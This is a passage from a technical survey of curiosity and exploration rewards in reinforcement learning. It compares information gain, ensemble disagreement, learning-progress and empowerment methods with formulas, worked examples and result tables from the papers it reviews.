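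Noise becomes less rewarding gradually, and this takes longer the more an agent has to learn about the random source. For the TV, it has to learn 256 picture probabilities instead of one bias. If the agent starts out considering every possible set of probabilities equally likely, it expects to gain about 0.6 bits of information from the first press. After 10,000 presses in which the pictures appeared about equally often, it still expects about 0.02 bits from the next one. The agent leaves the TV when it expects to learn more from something else in the room.

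### VIME

An idealised agent could apply Bayes' rule exactly to every hypothesis about its environment. For a neural network with thousands of weights, the exact calculation is out of reach. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate it with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. If $\phi$ denotes these numbers before a transition and $\phi'$ the numbers after an update on it, the reward is

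$$r^{i}_t=\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(w;\phi')\,\|\,q(w;\phi)\big),$$

where $q$ is the approximate belief and $\eta$ sets the strength of the drive to explore. The method estimates this divergence from a single gradient step, scaled by the curvature of the divergence, so it does not have to retrain the network for every transition.

The main tests were three simulated control tasks with very sparse rewards. In one, a car gets a point only when it escapes from a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached a goal in any of the three tasks, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. In a harder task, a two-link swimming robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs. With VIME, it learned coordinated movements before receiving any reward for them.

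Houthooft and colleagues also connect information gain with compression. When the approximation is exact, the same divergence in the opposite direction equals the amount by which learning shortens the model's description of the agent's history. Which direction they used made no significant difference in their experiments.

The quality of the approximation matters. VIME's own network treats every weight as independent of the others, a convenient assumption that is rarely true. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced it with a Bayesian network that has better uncertainty estimates and left the policy algorithm unchanged. Exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested.

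VIME also divides each information gain by a typical gain from recent trajectories. This keeps the reward at a useful size, but it partly undoes an advantage of information gain, which is that the reward fades as the model learns. If a fair coin were the only thing left to study, the gain and the typical gain would shrink together, so their ratio would stay near 1.

The states in these tasks were short lists of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) computed a similar reward in the latent space of a learned model. Both versions need the actual next state to compute the reward.

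### Variance among several models

An ensemble is a simpler stand-in for the agent's beliefs. Several models start from different random weights and learn from the agent's experience. They come to agree where they have plenty of data, and elsewhere they extrapolate in different ways. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use five models and reward the variance of their predictions:

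$$r^{i}_t=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert f_k(x_t,a_t)-\bar f(x_t,a_t)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\bar f$ is the average prediction. Each model trains on its own random sample of the stored transitions, drawn with replacement, a technique called the bootstrap.

This reward fades under noise because the models are trained to minimize squared error. When an outcome is random, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome, so with enough data all five models predict that average. Each remains wrong about individual outcomes, but the variance among their predictions goes to zero.

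Pathak and colleagues first tested this with handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s even after training had converged, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both digits.

The next test used the maze with a switchable TV from the *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the TV, and disagreement did better with it. Disagreement also beat prediction error in Atari games with sticky actions at a 50% repeat rate. In the ordinary, nearly deterministic versions, it matched the earlier methods or did slightly better. An approximation of a Bayesian network that needs less computation, and switches off random units to produce varied predictions, did worse than the ensemble with sticky actions.

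The formula does not contain the next observation, so an agent can evaluate an action before taking it and calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward. The researchers used these gradients to train a real robot arm with three objects in front of it. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a policy rewarded for prediction error. The prediction-error policy had a different reward and also learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, without those gradients. The comparison therefore shows that the complete method works on a robot, but not how much of the benefit comes from the reward.

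### MAX

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, keep closer to the original formula. Their method, MAX, treats the $N$ members of an ensemble as equally likely hypotheses about the environment, each predicting a full probability distribution $p_i$ over next states. The expected information gain is then the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

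$$u(s,a)=H\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\Big)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i).$$

Statisticians call this the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If every member predicts a uniform distribution over the TV's 256 pictures, the average prediction is also uniform, so both terms are 8 bits and the reward is zero. If each member is certain of a different picture behind the curtain, the second term is zero and the first is $\log_2 N$ bits.

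The estimated gain can therefore be at most 2.3 bits with five members and at most 5 bits with 32. Representing the curtain's 8 bits would take 256 members. This limit may partly explain why MAX needs a large ensemble. In the experiments of *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), MAX ran with 32 members, and it fell well behind the paper's own method as the ensemble got smaller.

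MAX plans inside its models. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen ensemble member predicts the next state, and the policy learns to reach states where the members' predictions conflict. Shyam and colleagues tested MAX on a chain of 50 states in which the effects of "left" and "right" were swapped at random in about half the states. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two established exploration methods had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes. With a random trap at the left end of the chain, MAX explored more slowly but still found the transitions. A simulated four-legged robot using MAX reached the far end of a U-shaped maze in 40 episodes. By then, agents rewarded for novelty only after encountering it were about halfway through.

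For continuous states, the entropy of a mixture of normal distributions has no exact formula, so MAX substitutes a related entropy that does. It also makes a less visible change. Each member estimates the noise variance $\Sigma_i$ of its prediction, and MAX pulls this estimate towards a fixed upper bound $\Sigma_U$:

$$\hat\Sigma_i=\Sigma_U-\lambda(\Sigma_U-\Sigma_i).$$

The researchers introduced this because an agent in a nearly deterministic world could otherwise waste effort on tiny differences between predicted variances. They set $\lambda=0.1$ in all continuous experiments, which gives the fixed bound a weight of 90% and the learned noise estimate 10%. At $\lambda=0$ every member would have the same variance everywhere, so only differences between the predicted averages would count.

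Shyam and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in MAX. The agent's beliefs do not change during an imagined trajectory, so a second visit to an uncertain place is worth as much as the first. In the chain, MAX sometimes planned to loop between two uncertain states instead of visiting many. In the room, it could plan to look behind the curtain several times and count the full gain each time, although only the first look would provide any information.

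### Plan2Explore

MAX worked on states given as short lists of numbers. Plan2Explore, by Sekar and colleagues, applies ensemble disagreement to the latent states of a world model that learns from images. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It trains a Dreamer-style world model on all stored experience.
2. It trains five small networks to predict one step ahead from the latent state and the action.
3. It trains an exploration policy on imagined trajectories, with the disagreement of the five networks as the reward.
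4. It acts in the real environment with this policy and stores the new experience.

The small networks take latent states as input and predict the encoder's features for the next image, a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers also tried predicting the deterministic part of the latent state, the stochastic part, or both. The encoder features worked best, possibly because predicting so many numbers requires larger networks.

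Sekar and colleagues derive the reward from the same difference of entropies as MAX. Each network predicts a mean $\mu_k$ for the next features $h_{t+1}$, and all five share a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The noise term is then a constant, so the agent can ignore it:

$$I(h_{t+1};w\mid s_t,a_t)=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathcal N(\mu_k,\sigma^2)\Big)-\text{const}.$$

The entropy of the mixture grows as the means move apart, but it is awkward to calculate. The method replaces it with the variance of the means:

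$$D(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_k-\bar\mu\rVert^2 .$$

After exploration, the agent receives a task in the form of a reward function. It labels its stored experience with these rewards, learns to predict them from latent states, and trains a task policy in imagination without any further contact with the environment. The researchers tested this on 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk, after 3.5 million steps of exploration. On eight of the tasks they also let agents explore for 1 million steps and then practise the task itself for 150,000. These are the average scores, with 1,000 as the maximum:

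| Agent | 20 tasks, no practice | 8 tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | 695 | 700 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Disagreement, planning one step ahead | – | 259 |
| MAX, adapted to images | – | 210 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |

Without practice, Plan2Explore beat the prediction-error agent on 12 of the 20 tasks and lost on 8. Almost half of its lead in average score comes from one task, swinging up a pendulum, where it scored 793 and the prediction-error agent scored 57. Random actions scored highest among the reward-free methods on four tasks. Each result averages only three runs, so small differences between agents mean little.

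The scores in the table depended more on whether the agent could plan towards expected novelty than on whether its reward was disagreement or surprise. The one-step agent used the same disagreement reward but could not plan towards states more than one step away from its stored experience, and it averaged 259, compared with 644 for the agent that could. The prediction-error agent planned in imagination, using a network that had learned to predict the error, and scored more than twice as much as the one-step agent.

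Exploring without a task also gave the world model more varied training data. When Dreamer collected data only while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward, its model was of little use for running backward or flipping. The model from Plan2Explore was useful for all of these tasks.

None of the 20 tasks had added noise, such as a noisy TV, sticky actions or random pixels, and the simulated physics is essentially deterministic. The experiments show that disagreement is a good guide to unexplored places, but they cannot test whether it separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

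### When some places are noisier than others

Sekar and colleagues say that the fixed-variance form also works where noise varies from place to place, in which case it measures information gain about the mean prediction. We can check this with a simple case.

Suppose a place gives readings with an unknown average and normally distributed noise of known variance $\sigma^2$. The agent starts with no idea of the average. After $n$ readings, its belief about the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the next reading has a total variance of $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/n$. The expected gain is

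$$\frac12\ln\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2}=\frac12\ln\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\approx\frac{1}{2n}\ \text{nats}.$$

The noise cancels out because, although a noisier place leaves the agent with a wider range of possible averages, each reading narrows that range by the same proportion as in a less noisy place.

Now let each member of an ensemble estimate the average from its own $n$ independent readings. The variance among their estimates is $\sigma^2/n$, and here the noise does not cancel. After 100 readings at each of two places, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other, the rewards are:

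| Reward | Quiet place ($\sigma=1$) | Noisy place ($\sigma=10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | about 1 | about 100 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.01 | 1 |
| Expected information gain | 0.005 nats | 0.005 nats |

The noisy place produces 100 times as much disagreement for the same information gain. An agent that always goes where disagreement is higher will keep $\sigma^2/n$ about equal at the two places, so it will visit the noisy one 100 times for each visit to the quiet one, while an agent that follows the true gain will divide its visits equally.

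The claim is therefore right about the long run, since disagreement goes to zero at both places, which is an advantage over prediction error. But disagreement is not the same as the information gain about the mean, which is roughly $D/(2\sigma^2)$ for small disagreements. The fixed-variance form leaves out the division by the local noise, which is harmless only if the noise is the same everywhere.

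The undivided variance is a reasonable choice if the aim is to know every average to the same absolute precision. Noisy places then need more visits, and keeping $\sigma^2/n$ equal across places makes the largest error as small as possible. Someone who needs accurate average predictions might prefer this to information gain, but it is a different objective and sends the agent to noisy places more often.

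The calculation also assumes that the members learn from independent data, which they rarely do. The bootstrap samples of Pathak and colleagues approximate independent data, because resampling produces about the same spread of $\sigma^2/n$. Sekar and colleagues also call their ensemble a bootstrap, but they attribute the differences between its members to the initial weights and the order of the data. If all members learned perfectly from the same readings, they would all predict the same average, and disagreement would be zero even if that average was still uncertain. Real networks do not learn perfectly, so their disagreement about a familiar place also depends on training details such as the learning rate. Training all members on the same data can reduce the agent's attraction to noise, but it also weakens the connection between disagreement and information gain.

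### Later use on robots and in driving

Disagreement also depends on what the ensemble predicts. A robot arm can produce plenty of uncertainty just by moving in empty space. Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023), in *ALAN*, therefore remove the robot from the camera image and train the ensemble to predict which of the remaining pixels will change. Their system rewards disagreement about these changes as well as the changes themselves. A real arm explored two toy kitchens with fewer than 150 trajectories of interaction, and could then open a cabinet or pick up a knife to match a picture of the goal.

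Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, use ensemble disagreement in DreamerV3's latent space to train a simulated car. The stochastic part of the latent state has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Eight small networks predict the probabilities of these values, and the reward is the variance among their predictions, averaged over the 1,024 probabilities. The agent explored one town for 500,000 steps with no task reward. They then froze the exploration policy and tested it on four routes in that town and four in another, counting a drive as a success if the car finished without leaving its lane or hitting anything. For comparison, they ran ICM and RND on the same world model.

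| Reward during exploration | Familiar town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| RND | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| ICM | 62.6% | 48.6% |

The agents then trained for 10,000 steps with a task reward in the first town. In the new town, the disagreement agent avoided collisions best, with a success rate of 94.8%, against 88.8% for RND and 85.0% for ICM. DreamerV3, which trained only on the task for the same total number of steps, reached 88.4%. In lane following, RND did slightly better than disagreement, with 95.0% against 93.7%.

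The rules for ending an episode probably explain much of why a policy with no task can complete a route. A collision, a lane violation or driving the wrong way ended the episode and any further reward, so an agent had to drive properly to keep exploring. These rules may also have favoured disagreement over ICM and RND. The disagreement reward is a variance, which is never negative, so a longer drive always adds reward. The formulas that Khanzada and Kwon give for ICM and RND subtract a running average from the error, which makes some rewards negative and weakens the incentive to keep driving.

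Predicting probabilities instead of unbounded features limits the effect of uneven noise. If $n$ independent observations give an estimate of a probability $p$, the variance of the estimate is $p(1-p)/n$, which cannot exceed $1/(4n)$. Some distortion remains. After the same large number of flips, a fair coin produces about 25 times as much disagreement as a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, although the expected gain from another flip is nearly the same for both. With discrete latent variables, an agent could avoid the distortion without additional networks, because it can calculate MAX's difference of entropies for each variable from the predicted probabilities alone.

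## Rewarding learning progress and subtracting the noise floor

Information gain and ensemble disagreement both require an estimate of what the agent does not know. An agent can avoid needing this estimate by tracking its own prediction error and receiving a reward when the error falls. This fall is called learning progress. The TV in the imaginary room produces none because practice doesn't improve the model's predictions of it, and the panel stops producing any once the model has mastered it. Learning progress also disappears where the model is too simple to capture a pattern or its training has got stuck. More data would not help in these cases, even though the world is predictable.

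There is also a direct argument for this reward. Suppose the aim is a world model with a low loss $\mathcal L_\mu$ on some set of test situations $\mu$. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, start from a reward equal to the improvement that each update brings:

$$r_t=\mathcal L_\mu(\theta_t)-\mathcal L_\mu(\theta_{t+1}).$$

If each step's reward is the drop in the model's test loss, the rewards over training add up to the first loss minus the last, so an agent that maximises their total minimises its final loss. This is impractical because testing the model after every step takes too much computation, and an agent in an unknown world has no test set. Practical methods instead measure the error on transitions that the agent happens to visit.

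### From falling error to saved bits

Schmidhuber's first reward, the raw prediction error, attracts an agent to noise. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, proposed a second reward to fix this. Beside the world model he trained a confidence module $C$, which predicts how large the model's error will be in a given situation. The module trains on each new error, and the reward is the resulting fall in its estimate, $C_{\text{before}}-C_{\text{after}}$. In the simplest case, each training step moves the estimate a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards the newest error $e_t$, so

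$$r_t=C_{\text{before}}-C_{\text{after}}=\kappa\,(C_{\text{before}}-e_t).$$

The reward is positive when the model predicts better than it recently has in that situation. At the TV, the errors scatter around their average, so the positive and negative rewards cancel out. Schmidhuber tested the idea in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who study curiosity in robots and in the brain, also argued in 2007 for rewarding errors that fall over time.

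Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, later restated the principle in terms of data compression. A model that predicts well lets the agent store its history in fewer bits, because likely events can have short codes. The reward is the number of bits that an improvement in the model saves on the whole history. In his terms, data are beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while the description is getting shorter:

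$$I(D,t)\propto\frac{\partial B(D,t)}{\partial t},$$

where $B$ is the beauty of the data $D$ and $I$ their interestingness. A dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring, but for opposite reasons. The history of the dark room is already as short as it can be, while the history of the noise can't be shortened at all.

The curtain example shows how this differs from information gain. Suppose the agent has looked ten times and stored each picture separately, at 8 bits each. Once the model learns that the picture never changes, it needs only 8 bits for the picture and a few more for the rule, instead of 80, which saves about 70 bits. The first look saved no bits, although its information gain was 8 bits for an agent whose model already included the rules.

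### Comparing the model with an older copy

An agent can also measure progress by keeping an old copy of its model and comparing the two on new data. The age of the copy matters. If it is only a few updates old, the difference is small and noisy, and the agent may abandon difficult material too early. Going further back requires storing every version in between, which Kim and colleagues consider impractical beyond about three versions of a deep network. Their method, γ-Progress, keeps one averaged copy instead:

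$$\theta_{\text{old}}\leftarrow\gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}},\qquad r=\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{old}})-\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

With their value of $\gamma=0.9995$, the copy averages over roughly the last 2,000 updates.

In the test of γ-Progress, an agent stood in the middle of a virtual room and could only turn and look. One quarter of the room held a motionless sphere, another a sphere moving back and forth, and another a sphere moving at random. The last held spheres with lifelike behaviour, such as chasing each other or playing peekaboo. γ-Progress learned faster than all the alternatives, including RND and ensemble disagreement, in seven of the eight versions of the lifelike behaviour, and finished with the lowest error in six. The reported error margins cover only the best five of ten runs, which makes the results look more reliable than they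 were. A built-in encoder gave the agent the exact position of everything in view, so the experiment did not involve a learned latent state.

### Subtracting the predicted variance

Instead of waiting for the error to fall, an agent can estimate the part that will never fall and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a standard decomposition of the expected squared error:

$$\text{error}=\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

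The variance comes from having seen only some of the possible data, and more data reduces it. The bias is a systematic error, as when a model is too simple. A model's noise floor therefore consists of the noise and any bias it can't remove.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, give the forward model a second output. For each element $j$ of the next observation, the network predicts a mean $\hat\mu_j$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_j^2$. The training loss and the reward are

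$$\mathcal L=\sum_j\left[\frac{(s_j-\hat\mu_j)^2}{\hat\sigma_j^2}+\lambda\log\hat\sigma_j^2\right],\qquad r^i=\sum_j\left[(s_j-\hat\mu_j)^2-\eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\right].$$

Predicting a high variance reduces the loss from large errors, but the logarithm penalises doing so everywhere. The loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma_j^2$ equals the average squared error divided by $\lambda$. The average reward is then $(1-\eta/\lambda)$ times the average squared error, so the agent is still rewarded for seeking noise whenever $\eta$ is smaller than $\lambda$.

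This simple calculation fits the results in Super Mario Bros., where the researchers varied both settings and measured how far the agent got:

| $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | Calculated reward from noise, relative to its variance | Distance without TV | Distance with TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 568 | 516 |
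| 2 | 10 | +0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |

The TV reduced the distance only in the two cases where the calculated reward from noise is positive.

The calculation also shows that the second output learns the typical size of the model's whole error, including the part that training could still remove. If this output adapts faster than the predicted mean, the reward for something learnable disappears before the model has learned it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent needs them most.

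In Mario and Space Invaders, the researchers added a "noisy TV", an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Their variance-based agent explored best with the TV present, while ICM, RND and ensemble disagreement were all vulnerable to it. The ensemble had resisted a simpler TV in small grid mazes. The researchers suggest that its estimate of epistemic uncertainty fails when the TV shows very many new images. Without a TV, ICM and RND did better than their agent, which worked on raw pixels.

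### Predicting the previous model's error

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to measuring progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains a dynamics model $f$ and a separate error model $g$. The reward is

$$r^i_t=g(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t=\log\Big(\tfrac1d\lVert o_{t+1}-f(o_t,a_t)\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of elements in an observation. The error model learns from a short queue of recent errors, all made before the latest update of $f$. It therefore predicts how well the previous version would have done. Apart from the logarithm and the factor $\kappa$, this is the difference in Schmidhuber's 1991 reward. The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement, so halving a small error counts as much as halving a large one.

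Hou and colleagues tested LPM in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, using ten runs per condition. LPM had the widest coverage in both noisy conditions. It visited 1,434 places on average with a flickering wall in the middle room, and 1,340 when choosing to do nothing brought up a random photograph. Without noise, the best method was EDT, which rewards distance from earlier observations in the same episode and visited 1,276 places. LPM was nearly equal, at about 1,269 places, a figure inferred from its average over the three conditions.

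The second test used a car that has to build up speed in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random numbers instead of its position and speed. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each method covered, averaged over five runs. EME is another reward based on the distance between states.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
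|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Subtracted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

LPM lost the least coverage to noise, but it ranked fifth without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, because its coverage there had a reported spread of 14.6 percentage points. LPM may have scored low without noise because it is slow to reward new places. When an agent first encounters something new, its prediction error is often higher than the error model's estimate, so the reward is negative. The reward becomes positive only when the agent returns and predicts better.

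In Atari games with added idle actions that could bring up random photographs, LPM did best in four of six games. With the noise, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without the noise, but lost all of that score with it.

### What LPM's theorem proves

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the likelihood, their reward is at least $\mathrm{IG}/c$, where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information gain and $c$ is a positive constant, and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, because it does not guarantee that the observation with the larger reward has the larger information gain.

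In a small example that meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem's reward and information gain rank two observations in opposite orders. Suppose an agent considers ten hypotheses equally likely. The first observation is equally likely under nine of them and $10^{15}$ times less likely under the tenth. The second is equally likely under five and 100 times less likely under the other five. The information gain is 0.15 bits for the first and 0.92 bits for the second, but the theorem's reward, multiplied by $c$, is 5.0 bits for the first and 3.3 bits for the second. The reward is large when an observation strongly contradicts a hypothesis, even if ruling out that hypothesis changes the agent's beliefs very little.

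The theorem also averages over the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters, while the algorithm averages over recent errors of a single model. The theorem therefore helps explain the shape of the reward but doesn't guarantee that the implemented reward follows information gain.

### A critic that learns the noise floor

*Curiosity-Critic* derives a similar reward from the model's errors on its whole history. Suppose each update brings a reward equal to the total fall in error on every transition visited so far. A transition first visited at time $t$ counts in that update and all later ones. Without discounting, its intermediate errors cancel, which leaves the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training:

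$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[e_t(\theta_t)-e_t(\theta_{T+1})\big],$$

where $e_t(\theta)$ is the error of model $\theta$ on the transition made at time $t$. The final error is unknown during training, so the method replaces it with an estimate of the noise floor. A small network $\phi$, the critic, learns this estimate from the model's errors immediately after each update:

$$r^i_t=e_t(\theta_t)-\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

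Setting the floor to zero gives the first 1991 reward, the raw error. Setting it to the error after a single update gives one-step progress, $e_t(\theta_t)-e_t(\theta_{t+1})$, which the paper treats as the second 1991 reward. Schmidhuber's main design used the change in the confidence module instead, so the test below doesn't directly evaluate that design.

The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell on the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels. Each cell on the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started at the border, on the noisy side, and moved for 35,000 steps. The table shows the model's final error on the left half, averaged over five runs, and how much time the agent spent there late in training. The oracle knew the true noise floor of every cell.

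| Reward | Final error | Late time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on pixel patterns | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on grid position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic as a lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Neural critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Oracle | 1.74 | 95.3% |

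The neural critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true floor after 400 steps. The model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 34,400 for one-step progress. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes the advantage to the time spent on learnable cells, but the table only partly supports this. The agent with visit counts spent more time on those cells than the agent with RND on grid positions, yet finished with more than twice the error. The agent with the lookup-table critic did well while spending only 32% of its time there. The rewards must also have affected something else, perhaps how evenly or how early the agents visited the learnable cells.

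This is a workshop paper with one small environment. A random walk is an unusually strong baseline in that environment because there are no obstacles and the agent starts next to the learnable half. A random walk would do much worse in a maze.

### Why one-step progress lost to random walking

*Curiosity-Critic* explains the failure of one-step progress by the noisiness of a single error measurement. There is also a more systematic problem, because the method trains on an observation and then measures the improvement on the same observation. Suppose an update moves the prediction a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards the observed pattern $x$. The error falls from $e$ to $(1-\kappa)e$, so the reward is

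$$e-(1-\kappa)e=\kappa e.$$

This holds even when $x$ is pure noise. The average error on a noisy cell never falls below about 7.07, yet every visit appears to bring progress, because the model has moved slightly towards a pattern that will never recur. In this simplest case, one-step progress is the raw error scaled down. The actual network shares weights between cells and uses a more complicated update, which may be why one-step progress did much better than raw error.

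LPM and γ-Progress avoid this problem by measuring the current model's error on new observations before training on them. Memorising one random picture doesn't help a model predict the next one.

### Two rewards with opposite signs

LPM and *Curiosity-Critic* train nearly the same extra network, one that estimates the model's recent error from the situation and the action. But LPM subtracts the current error from the estimate, while *Curiosity-Critic* subtracts the estimate from the current error. For pure noise, both differences average about zero. For something learnable, they can point in opposite directions. If the recent average error is 3 and the current error is 2, LPM's difference is positive and *Curiosity-Critic*'s is −1, which the grid experiment clips to zero. (LPM uses logarithms, but the sign is the same.)

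A fixed pattern has a noise floor of zero, so subtracting the true floor would give a *Curiosity-Critic* reward of 2. The critic can't estimate that floor accurately early on, because it learns from a model that still makes large errors. In the grid, its estimates for learnable cells rose at first and fell only as the model improved, so on these cells it was estimating recent error rather than the floor. A positive reward then means that the error is higher than usual, either because the cell is unfamiliar or because the model has forgotten it. The good results therefore support the reward as implemented more strongly than they support the derivation behind it.

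### When the latent states move

Hou and colleagues measure errors on observations, and so does *Curiosity-Critic*. On latent states, encoder drift would also make errors rise or fall, even when the model has learned nothing about the world.

Suppose the encoder shrinks all its codes by 10% and the forecasts shrink with them. The squared error falls by 19%, and LPM gives a reward of about 0.21 for every transition, including presses of the TV button, until the error model adjusts to the smaller errors. Dividing the codes by their length, as BYOL-Explore does, would prevent this, but it would not help when the encoder starts to keep more detail. If the TV's 256 pictures first share 16 codes and later each get their own, the unavoidable surprise rises from 4 to 8 bits. *Curiosity-Critic* would then add up to 4 bits to the reward for each press until the critic had learned the new floor, while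 LPM's reward would be negative.

An older copy of the model has a different problem if it receives codes from the new encoder, because it never trained on those inputs. The new model then looks better everywhere, even at the TV. An agent could compare both versions on decoded images, but it would again measure errors in irrelevant pixels. It could also freeze the encoder or update it slowly, but the representation would then adapt less to new experience.

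*Curiosity-Critic* claims that its method carries over directly to learned features, since the critic can estimate the floor of any error measure, but it does not test this. The closest evidence comes from Mavor-Parker and colleagues, who subtracted predicted variance from the prediction error in ICM's learned features in the Atari game Bank Heist. The ordinary ICM agent fell into the game's natural trap, repeatedly re-entering the maze and dropping dynamite, while the modified agent avoided it. Subtracting a slowly learned expectation from the latent prediction error also helped the robot system DySCOVER, although its problem was abrupt movement rather than a noisy TV.

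## Rewarding control over future latent states

Rewards for information gain and learning progress soon fade at the lamp panel, although it is the only device in the imaginary room that lets the agent choose among several results. Empowerment rewards this kind of choice. A state has high empowerment if the agent's actions there make a large and predictable difference to what follows. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general substitute for utility functions that someone has to design and adjust for each new case.

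### The case for control

An agent that doesn't know its future task can still tell good positions from bad ones. An agent holding a key can open a door or leave it shut, while an agent at the bottom of a pit gets much the same result from every action. Holding the key is probably the better starting point for almost any task. An agent that values control also has a reason to stay intact without a separate reward for survival, because a broken agent affects nothing and has an empowerment of zero.

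Empowerment depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, so it doesn't shrink as the agent learns. Randomness that the agent cannot control doesn't increase it either. In the simulations in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, meeting another agent whose behaviour was hard to predict lowered the first agent's empowerment. Agents that maximised empowerment therefore avoided collisions, even though their reward had no term for collisions.

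### Empowerment as channel capacity

In communication theory, the capacity of a channel is the most information that a sender can get through it by choosing messages well. Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the messages and the next state as what arrives at the other end:

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big].$$

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the two terms of empowerment as the variety of outcomes and the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. Without noise, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

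For the devices in the room, the terms have these values under the best choice of actions:

| Device | Variety of outcomes | Unpredictability given the action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel with four buttons | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Panel with faulty wiring | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| TV, pressing or not pressing | 5 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Curtain, picture unknown | 5 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
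| Curtain, picture known | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

With the faulty wiring, each button lights its own lamp with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. The agent loses two thirds of its control over the lamps.

The TV starts blank, and the agent presses its button half the time. The 256 pictures add 4 bits to the variety of outcomes and 4 bits to the unpredictability, and these cancel. The remaining 1 bit is whether the agent pressed the button, which anyone could tell from the screen. Noise set off by an action therefore adds nothing to empowerment, but it doesn't reduce it to zero either. The curtain gives 1 bit of empowerment both before and after the first look, whereas its information gain was 8 bits at first and zero afterwards.

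As with the other rewards, empowerment depends on what information the encoder keeps. If the latent state records only that some picture is visible, the TV still provides 1 bit of empowerment, because the press remains detectable. If the latent state leaves out the lamps, the panel provides 0 bits.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

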